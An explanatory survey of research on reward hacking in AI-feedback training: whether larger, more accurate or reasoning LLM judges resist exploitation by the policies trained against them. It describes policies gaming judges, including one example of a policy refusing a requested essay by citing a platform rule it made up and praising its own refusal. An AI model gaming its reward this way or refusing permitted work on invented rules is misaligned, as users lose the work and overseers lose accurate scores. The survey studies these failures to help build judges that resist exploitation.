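# Whether stronger language-model judges are harder to exploit when models are trained against them

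## What makes a judge strong, and what does it mean to exploit one?

Developers now train many language models partly on the verdicts of other language models, because no simple rule can mark an essay, a summary or a piece of advice right or wrong, and hiring people to read every attempt costs too much. A second model, the judge, scores each output, and its scores become the reward for the model in training, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy. This method is called AI feedback. Judges make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs the judge wrongly scored highly. Scores can therefore rise while the work stays the same or gets worse, which researchers call exploiting the judge, or reward hacking.

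A stronger judge is the natural remedy when models learn to exploit the one they are trained against. Whether it works depends on what "stronger" means and what the judge is supposed to prevent, and published experiments differ on both.

Judges also differ in form. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish reward models that output only a number from generative ones, which write a critique that contains or leads to the score. An ordinary chat model can also serve as a judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked off-the-shelf models whether a solution's final answer was correct, yes or no, and turned the relative probability of the two words into a reward between 0 and 1.

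### The training loop

In each turn of the loop, the policy receives a prompt and writes one or more answers. The judge reads the prompt and each answer and returns a score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A run repeats this hundreds of times, sometimes more than a thousand, each time starting from the slightly altered policy. The algorithm uses the judge's scores, not the true quality of the answers, so it reinforces a wrong answer as much as a right one with the same score.

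A flaw in the judge matters only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's exposure as the number of answers per training step, times the share of them that show the pattern, times the judge's false-positive rate on it (how often the judge accepts the pattern although it is wrong). For example, some judges mark a lone opening brace as a correct solution to a maths problem. If 2% of 256 answers per step consist of that brace and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure is about three rewarded answers per step.

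Three ways of applying the judge's scores recur in the experiments.

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values of n up to 60,000.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath work, compares several answers to the same prompt, often eight. Each answer's score r becomes an advantage, the size and direction of the push it receives:

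$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. If the judge only accepts or rejects, the formula of Lyu and colleagues gives an advantage of about 2.5 to the only accepted answer in a group of eight, but about 0.5 to each answer when six are accepted. Fooling the judge therefore brings the largest advantage on prompts where few of the policy's other answers are accepted.

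Online DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The original version takes its pairs from a fixed dataset. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead generate pairs during training in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes two new answers at each step, and a language model picks the better one. Overoptimization can still occur without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates in DPO-style training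 follow the same kind of rise-and-fall curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning.

Optimization pressure is how strongly any of these methods optimizes against the judge. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is how far, in units called nats, the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. For best-of-n the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 60,000 draws come to about 10 nats. KL divergence is a decent measure for comparing runs of one method but a poor one for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain or the same damage, and they warn against comparing the two on that scale. KL can also grow a lot through changes in the policy that are unrelated to the reward.

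### Four meanings of "stronger"

In the simplest sense, a stronger judge is a larger one. Gao and colleagues varied their reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and held the rest of the setup fixed.

A second meaning is static accuracy, which is how often the judge is right on a fixed set of outputs that nobody has optimized against it. Many studies report a related measure, such as agreement with a better judge, or AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Larger judges tend to have higher static accuracy, but fine-tuning can change a judge's accuracy without changing its size. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to imitate a larger judge's scores. Its agreement with that judge rose from 42 to 88, on a scale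 where 100 is perfect, while its number of parameters stayed the same.

Judges also differ in how much they reason. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before it gives a score, and the same model can write more or less. Liu and colleagues made three versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per verdict.

The last meaning of strength is the capability gap, or how far the judge's skill exceeds the policy's. There is no agreed unit for it. The crudest measure is the ratio of parameter counts. Wang instead subtracts the log-odds of the policy's accuracy on the task from the log-odds of the judge's AUC. This gap can rank judges in the opposite order from AUC alone. In Wang's study, a 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the answers of a policy that solved 33% of problems, a gap of 2.40. A 7-billion-parameter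 judge had a higher AUC, 0.873, but its policy solved 61% of problems, so the gap was only 1.49. Anyone who claims that the stronger judge should resist exploitation for longer therefore has to specify whether strength means AUC or the capability gap.

### Onset, depth and peak

Resistance to exploitation also has several parts. One is onset, the point in training when exploitation begins. Lyu and colleagues place onset at the first of two consecutive evaluations in which the share of wrong-but-accepted outputs of one pattern is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value. Wrong answers that the judge already accepted before training therefore don't count as exploitation.

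Depth is how severe exploitation is once it stops rising. Wang measures it late in training as a fooled fraction, which is roughly the increase in the judge's false positive rate as a share of the largest increase possible. Onset and depth are easy to confuse if the threshold for onset is poorly chosen. Wang first set the threshold at a fooled fraction of 0.5, which three of four runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy never reached. At a threshold of 0.3, the estimated onset was around step 49, so the judge had kept exploitation at a moderate level rather than delaying it for the whole run.

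The third quantity is the peak, the highest true quality that the policy reaches during training. In overoptimization, true quality first rises along with the training score and then falls while the score keeps rising. A developer who can see the peak can stop there and keep the gain, but no one can tell from the training judge's scores alone that the peak has passed. Exploitation also includes runs that have no meaningful peak because true quality never improves.

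### Measuring exploitation

All of this requires some way to measure true quality. Mathematics provides the cleanest one, because the experimenter can hide the correct answers from the judge and use them only for measurement. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with judges that were given only the problem and the proposed solution. Over 150 steps of training against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

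The accepted errors are often ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly finds 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this solution a score of 0.82 and accepted it.

Accuracy may stay flat because of the judge or because the training recipe is too weak to teach anything. To distinguish these causes, Wang repeated the recipe with the true answers as reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward does explain that policy's earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so the cause remains unclear for that policy. Measured gains also depend on how answers are generated. By step 50 under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's randomly sampled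 answers had become 13 points more accurate, while its answers under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next token, had improved by 0.4 points. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured.

Automatic marking also makes errors, though the rates were low in these studies. Wang checked 300 accepted answers that the marking script had marked wrong and found that it had misread 5.7% of them. Lyu and colleagues' hidden checker matched a hand audit on 195 of 200 answers; the other five were correct but in the wrong format.

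For tasks without an answer key, such as writing essays or giving advice, researchers mostly follow the design of Gao and colleagues, who wanted to avoid the cost of human labels. They treated the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. The large model is the reference judge, which most papers call the "gold" judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a reference judge with 70 billion parameters and trains policies against reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Liu and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their reference judge.

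The design is sound only for measuring divergence between the two judges. When the training judge's score rises and the reference judge's falls, the policy has exploited an error that only the training judge makes. When both rise, the scores don't show whether the work has improved or the policy has found an error that both judges share. Shared errors are quite likely where the training judge learned from the reference judge's labels.

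Liu and colleagues ran into this problem. Some of their policies earned steadily higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, so the training looked successful from the scores alone. But when they read the outputs, they found that one policy, asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, had refused, cited a platform rule against writing essays that it had made up, declared its response finished, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. They inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and it did this in all of them. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not help. So a falling reference score is fairly good evidence of exploitation, but a rising one is weak evidence against it until somebody reads the outputs.

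### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

An invented example shows the role of rare errors. Suppose that at the start of training, 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 39% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in an unusual way that the judge always accepts. The judge gives these three classes mean scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 1.00. If we treat the scores as acceptance rates, the judge is right about 91% of the time.

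Training multiplies each class's share by an exponential of its score and then rescales the shares so that they sum to one:

$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times \exp(\text{score}/b)$$

Rafailov and colleagues give this rule as the exact optimum for a policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty of b for each nat of KL divergence from its starting point. When b is small, the penalty for moving away is small, so the pressure is high.

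A better judge might have mean scores of 0.98, 0.02 and 1.00. It would be right about 97% of the time but would still always accept the peculiar form.

| b | First judge: correct answers | First judge: exploiting form | Better judge: correct answers | Better judge: exploiting form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 3% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 11% | 98% | 2% |
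| 0.02 | 29% | 71% | 96% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 89% | 11% |
| 0.002 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Under the first judge, the policy gets much better before it collapses. Mild pressure removes the ordinary errors, which score far below everything else. After that, the policy can score higher only by replacing correct answers, which score 0.90, with the exploiting form, which scores 1.00. The judge's average score rises throughout, from 0.57 before training to 0.90, 0.91, 0.97 and finally 1.00, when almost nothing the policy writes is correct.

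Improving the judge on 99% of the answers delays this. The exploiting form overtakes correct answers when b falls to the difference between their scores divided by the logarithm of 60, the ratio of their starting shares. This happens at about 0.024 for the first judge and 0.005 for the better one, so b has to fall to about a fifth of the value. The share of correct answers also peaks slightly higher with the better judge, at around 98% compared with 97%, but it falls to the same level under enough pressure.

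Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applied the same rule to five possible outputs, two of which were rare, poor and overrated. True reward rose from 0.31 to a peak near 0.67, then fell to 0.40. Wahi draws the same conclusion, that a class of mistakes can be too rare to show up in a judge's test results and still dominate what the policy produces after optimization.

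Even the delay depends on the method. If every answer gets exactly the mean score for its class, best-of-n picks an exploiting answer whenever one is among the candidates, however small its lead. With 69 draws, that happens half the time under either judge. GRPO behaves similarly because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of seven correct answers and one exploiting answer, the exploiting answer's advantage is about 2.5 whether it leads by 0.10 or by 0.02. Real scores vary from answer to answer, so an exploiting answer with a narrow lead would often not score highest, and the better judge would regain some of its benefit.

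In another respect the exponential rule is too pessimistic. It assumes that training finds every form with a nonzero share, however tiny, whereas a real run can reinforce only what the policy actually writes. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 responses from their untrained policy for 14 known kinds of judge-fooling answer and found 19 such answers. Their control runs from a policy without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so they had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning in order to study exploitation. However, the experiments of Wang, of Lyu and colleagues and (by default) of Liu and colleagues did not penalize KL divergence. In the terms of the example, nothing keeps b from shrinking, and the length of the run is the main limit on the pressure.

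Changing the order of the scores would remove the incentive. Suppose the first judge, which is right 91% of the time, gave the exploiting form a score of 0.85 instead of 1.00. It would still accept a worthless kind of answer 85% of the time, and its average accuracy would barely change. But the form would now score below correct answers, so each increase in pressure would make it rarer. At b = 0.01, it would make up about 0.01% of outputs, and nearly all the rest would be correct. This judge would withstand more pressure than the one with 97% accuracy. For the same reason, a judge that overrates everything equally does no harm, which Wahi shows with a score that equals true quality plus a constant.

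Random error is fairly harmless too. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy score were true quality plus well-behaved, independent noise, true quality would keep rising with the score, though more slowly. In their experiments, true quality started to fall, so their reward models must have had other kinds of error.

The repair works only where the policy can produce correct answers. On a problem it never solves, the exploiting form, at 0.85, competes only with ordinary errors, at 0.05, and grows from 1% to 97% of outputs at b = 0.1. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues are consistent with this. With planted patterns, exploitation began in 12 of 21 runs on problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and in none of the runs on problems it had solved five to seven times.

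## Do larger judges hold out longer under training?

In the invented example, the more accurate judge delayed the policy's collapse but didn't prevent it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found much the same with real reward models, varying size instead of accuracy. Later studies still use the same design and the same two curves.

They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of their reward models, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the reference scores to a standard deviation of 1. With d for the square root of KL divergence, one formula for each method fitted the policy's quality R, as the reference judge scored it:

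$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas α governs the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where each curve turns:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality peaks at d = | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| The whole gain is gone at d = | α/β | exp(α/β) |

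A best-of-n policy has therefore lost all its gains once its KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is about 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right near the start, and they chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

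### What size changes in the curves

Both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size under best-of-n. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of α fit every size, and β fell as the reward model grew.

At a KL divergence of one nat, d is 1 and log d is 0, so the formula gives R = α whatever β is. According to the fit, then, a reward model with 3 million parameters and one with 3 billion produce the same gain at one nat. Size helps only at larger divergences, but there it helps a lot. For example, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 (invented values), the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20 and rises from 1.36 to 1.79. In these experiments, a larger reward model thus delayed the decline and raised the peak, with the bigger effect on timing. It did not prevent the decline, because any β above zero eventually lowers quality without limit.

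Gao and colleagues suggest that the α term comes from ordinary noise in the scores, and the β term mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. On this interpretation, the pattern arises because larger reward models make fewer such mistakes. They did not test this interpretation of the fit separately.

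The reference judge is the weak point of the design because it can also misjudge answers. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a 12-million-parameter reward model picked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates it picked "A sponge", which the reference judge scored at 0.48. From 100 it picked an answer about a tornado. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the reference score fell to −0.34, which is the kind of error the design should catch. But from 30,000 candidates it picked an answer about potholes, and the reference judge scored that at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

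Errors of this second kind probably make the larger reward models look better than they are. The biggest one had half as many parameters as the reference judge, the same architecture, and labels that came from the reference judge, so it very likely shared more of that judge's mistakes than a model a thousand times smaller did. Some of the benefit of size may therefore come from closer imitation of the reference judge. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason why results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to real use.

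### Two policy sizes, and three more

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger policy did not exploit a reward model's errors sooner, although a more capable policy might be expected to. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against each of two reward models, one with 12 million parameters and one with 3 billion. The 6-billion policy started from a higher score and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between the training score and the reference score. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had moved less in KL terms.

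This surprised them, and they warn that they tested only two policy sizes. They also warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may no longer hold once policies can.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. In its medical experiments, GPT-4o-mini checked answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of reference judges checked GPT-4o-mini. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had started to credit, the share that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points, and the rise was similar for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but they didn't exploit GPT-4o-mini noticeably faster.

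### Judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

The reward models of 2022 output only a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) asked whether size still helps when the judge is a language model that writes its verdict, using creative writing as the task.

They started with pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without giving reasons. This reference judge then relabelled about 21,800 pairs of human stories. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those labels, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

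Judges of every size came in two kinds. The answer-only judges output just "A" or "B", like the reference judge, and learned by imitating the labels directly (supervised fine-tuning). The reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first and learned through GRPO, with a reward for matching the reference judge's label.

The researchers trained the policies, also Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by online DPO with 192 prompts per step. The judge compared every pair of stories in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The researchers saved a set of stories every 10 steps. The reference judge compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 to winning about 91%.

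They paired all five judge sizes with the 4-billion-parameter policy and the other three policy sizes with the 4-billion-parameter judge, then ran each of these eight combinations with both kinds of judge.

With answer-only judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached higher peak ratings when trained against larger judges, even those larger than itself. Its peak was 1,488 with a 4-billion judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion judge. At those ratings, stories from the policy trained against the 14-billion judge would win about 79% of comparisons with stories from the policy trained against the 4-billion judge. With reasoning judges, the corresponding peaks were roughly 1,350, 1,507 and 1,451, so the 14-billion judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion one.

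Raychev and colleagues summarize all 16 runs by regressing the average of each run's five best ratings on the logarithms of judge size and policy size. Doubling the judge's size was associated with about 136 more points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size was associated with 176 and 119 more points, respectively. The regression has six coefficients for 16 runs, so its close fit (an R² of 95%) is not very impressive, and they present the regression only as a description of these runs.

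Whether it is better to put parameters into the judge or the policy seems to depend on the kind of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total and an answer-only judge, an 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge scored 1,645, and the reverse split scored 1,513. With a reasoning judge, the split with the larger judge did better, scoring 1,488 against 1,402.

These differences between sizes have no published intervals. The published intervals compare the two kinds of judge at the same size. Each rating comes from a single training run, and the intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they exclude variation between training runs. Even so, they are between 133 and 415 points wide. The 61-point difference between the 4-billion and 8-billion answer-only judges is small by comparison, as is the 56-point drop from the 8-billion to the 14-billion reasoning judge, so the irregularity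 among reasoning judges could be noise. The 231-point difference between the 4-billion and 14-billion answer-only judges is harder to dismiss as noise.

### A higher peak is not yet a longer resistance

The best runs in this study peaked between steps 420 and 460, and the recordings end at about step 460. Most of these policies were still at or near their best when measurement stopped. The sweep therefore shows how much a policy gains from a larger judge in a fixed amount of training, but provides little evidence of how long the judge would have held out after that.

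A separate sweep by Raychev and colleagues supports this reading. They varied how strongly DPO pulled the model towards its starting policy while training it against an answer-only judge. The peak rating was highest with the weakest pull, at 1,122, compared with 357 with the strongest. If the judge had been close to being exploited, weakening the pull should have lowered the peak rating.

Policies did learn to exploit the reasoning judges within the training window. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. By the end, the reference judge gave a slightly higher rating, 542, to a policy trained against the same model without any judge training. These ratings come from a smaller set of comparisons, so they are not on the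 same scale as the ratings above.

Policy size mattered here, unlike in the 2022 experiments. Against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion policy at around step 130. The largest policy also reached the highest peak, so it improved more before it declined. Gao and colleagues located their peaks by KL divergence and this study by training step, but that difference alone doesn't explain the conflict, since their larger policy changed less per step. With one run per setting, the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

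### More accurate judges, worse policies

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge's labels more often than the answer-only judges did. Judge training greatly affected this agreement, which rose from 60.0% to 83.2% for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Anyone choosing a judge by static accuracy would have picked a reasoning judge each time and usually got a worse policy, according to the reference judge. The table shows the difference in peak rating for the eight combinations. Positive numbers mean the answer-only judge trained the better policy.

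| Policy | Judge | Answer-only minus reasoning, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. Policies trained against them lost an average of 60 points between peak and final rating, compared with 130 for policies trained against reasoning judges.

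More accurate versions of the same judge also did not always train better policies. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at intervals during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's agreement with the reference labels rose throughout, from 59.7% to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 version trained a better policy than the step-300 version.

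They point to a property of DPO that could explain this. When a judge ranks a pair in the wrong order, the resulting change in the training update depends on how strongly that pair bears on the policy's parameters. One wrong verdict can therefore shift the policy much more than another, even though both count equally toward the judge's accuracy score. The pairs also change as the policy changes, so a judge's accuracy on human stories may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the stories it compares during training. GRPO may also have rewarded reasoning that reached the right verdict on human stories for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. The study measured none of these effects directly.

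### Testing the result

In this comparison, one kind of judge learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, so the difference in results could come from the training method, the written reasoning, or both.

A more serious doubt concerns the reference judge, which agrees with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out human stories. Nobody has measured its agreement with readers on stories written by a trained policy. It is also an answer-only judge from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues consider whether fine-tuned judges revert to their original models' preferences when the text becomes unfamiliar. If answer-only models share such preferences, an answer-only reference would favour policies trained by answer-only judges. They suggest checking whether the reference judge's judgements move closer to those of the original Qwen3-32B on policy outputs from late in training,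 but have not done so.

As a second check, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, compared the two policies' stories on 40 prompts in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 40 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges. The answer-only side won 17 of the first 40 and 25 of the second, or 52.5% of the 80 comparisons (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). The paper calls this inconclusive, and it is inconclusive about which kind of judge is better, but it does give some evidence about the size of the advantage. The Elo gaps in those two settings imply about 60 wins out of 80, or 75%, well above the top of the interval. Either the second judge is much noisier than the reference judge, or a good part of the advantage appears only when the reference judge does the scoring.

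The stories give some reason to be suspicious of their high ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line, yet the reference judge still rated them highly. Readers who saw the stories one at a time might agree with those ratings, but when a policy opens almost every story identically, both judges are at least overrating some feature of its stories.

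These doubts also apply to the size effect. A larger answer-only judge is closer in size to the reference judge and shares its family, format and labels. The 2022 design had the same problem. The second opinion compared kinds of judge, not sizes, so it gives no independent support for the finding that larger judges train better writers.

### Evidence from outside the reference-judge design

Human ratings avoid the problem, and one study of image and video generation includes them. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained judges of 1 to 26 billion parameters at ByteDance. The judge compares two images made from the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it gives to the word "yes", meaning that the new image beats the reference image. People then checked whether the images matched their prompts. The score of one image model, Seedream-3.0, rose from 74.1 without this training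 to 74.9 with the 1-billion judge, 81.6 with the 8-billion judge and 84.8 with the 26-billion judge. The score of another, FLUX.1-dev, rose from 67.0 to 70.7 with the smallest judge, more than half of the total gain, and to 73.6 with the largest.

This is good evidence that larger judges lead to better results, but it doesn't establish that they are harder to exploit. Wu and colleagues say that their large judges resolve reward hacking. Their evidence is that rewards stayed spread out late in training with the 26-billion-parameter judge but bunched together with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter judges. Bunched rewards might mean that the image model had collapsed into a few high-scoring tricks, or that the smaller judge's "yes" probabilities had reached their maximum. A direct test would track the judge's score and the human score through the same run and look for the point where they diverge,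 but Wu and colleagues report no such comparison.

For text, the clearest evidence of what a small judge gets wrong comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. It tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to user requests, with and without a correction for style. The largest reward model gave the best score with the correction. With the 7-billion reward model, the score depended heavily on whether the correction was applied, and answers grew longer during training. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion model. Size therefore seems to have removed, or at least weakened, one well-known form of exploitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar pattern for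 DPO, where the policy also serves as its own reward model. Smaller models rely more heavily on simple features such as length.

*Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to collapse early. Averaging the loss over whole answers and squashing rewards into a range from −1 to 1 extended the stable period from 350 steps to 950. Training against the 72-billion-parameter model required neither change. However, the developers tested the two reward models on different policies, and the best checkpoints with the larger one came at steps 500 and 600, so these results don't establish that the larger judge lasts longer.

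Lasting longer brought little improvement. Between steps 550 and 950, the ArenaHard score of the policy trained against the smaller reward model rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8.

The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), moved to a reasoning judge with 235 billion parameters but still adjusted the reward for length and added a bonus for concise, good-quality answers. Both adjustments came from an earlier recipe, so their use doesn't prove that such a large judge needs them, but it does suggest an unwillingness to rely on size alone.

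The third possible benefit of a larger judge, a lower final level of exploitation, has the least evidence in these sweeps. In Wang's mathematics experiments, however, a 7-billion-parameter judge did hold exploitation by the smaller policy to a moderate level.

Larger judges sometimes do worse. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compares reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one led to better results on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it started ahead but lost more as the policy sampled more answers per prompt. On AlignBench, which tests how well answers suit users, the smaller reward model was clearly better. The reason may be that a larger reward model can fit the noise in its preference data more closely. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the split between tasks, since people disagree far more about good chat answers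 than about answers to mathematics problems.

### Preference data sets a limit that size may not lift

A judge that learns from comparisons can know only so much about what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* turns this into a bound on the gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data, and p is the chance that a given answer suits the prompt. The second part of the bound holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more optimization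 pressure cannot help.

The bound holds however one uses the comparisons, so within this theoretical model a larger judge cannot beat it. The limit also grows slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The measured peaks followed that square root closely for reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, although the experiments only selected among or reweighted existing answers and never trained a policy.

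The model does leave out generalization, the ability that size is most likely to improve. It treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so a comparison teaches the judge only about the answers being compared. Real judges generalize from one answer to similar ones, and larger models usually do this better. Real judges also draw on knowledge from earlier training. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this by first training a reward model to recognize whether two answers come from the same language model, which needs no human labels. After fine-tuning on human rankings, their 7-billion-parameter reward model predicted preferences with accuracy 5.8 percentage points higher than a conventional one with 72 billion parameters. How a judge is trained can evidently matter more than a tenfold difference in size, at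 least for accuracy on a fixed set of answers.

Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of size depended on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues then hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would resist optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this among reward models of one kind. It does not seem to hold across kinds, since the reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues had the higher static accuracy, but the policies trained against them were usually worse.

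## Does a judge that reasons before scoring resist better?

Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate than judges that only gave an answer, but the policies trained against them were usually worse. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, compared the same two kinds of judge with a different recipe and got the opposite ranking. Only the policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving, as scored by a reference judge. But the policies' outputs give reason to doubt that ranking.

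### Teaching judges to reason like the reference judge

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it scores. At its highest reasoning effort, it gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The answers came from Tulu 3, an open collection of user requests with answers by various models. About 164,000 scored answers became training data for Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

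The non-reasoning judges learned by imitation to output only the score. The reasoning judges first imitated everything gpt-oss-120b had written, including its reasoning, a method called distillation. They then went through GRPO, with a reward for predicting the right score:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

Here ŝ is the judge's score, s is the reference judge's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A score two points off still gets a reward of 0.95, while an invalid one gets −1. GRPO mostly fixed formatting. It cut malformed outputs, such as ones that never stopped, from 5–10% after distillation to under 1%. So these judges learned mostly by copying the reference judge's reasoning.

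Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct were then trained against the judges for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The reward was the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40% thus returns 8.4, so the reward can distinguish answers more finely than a whole-number score. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

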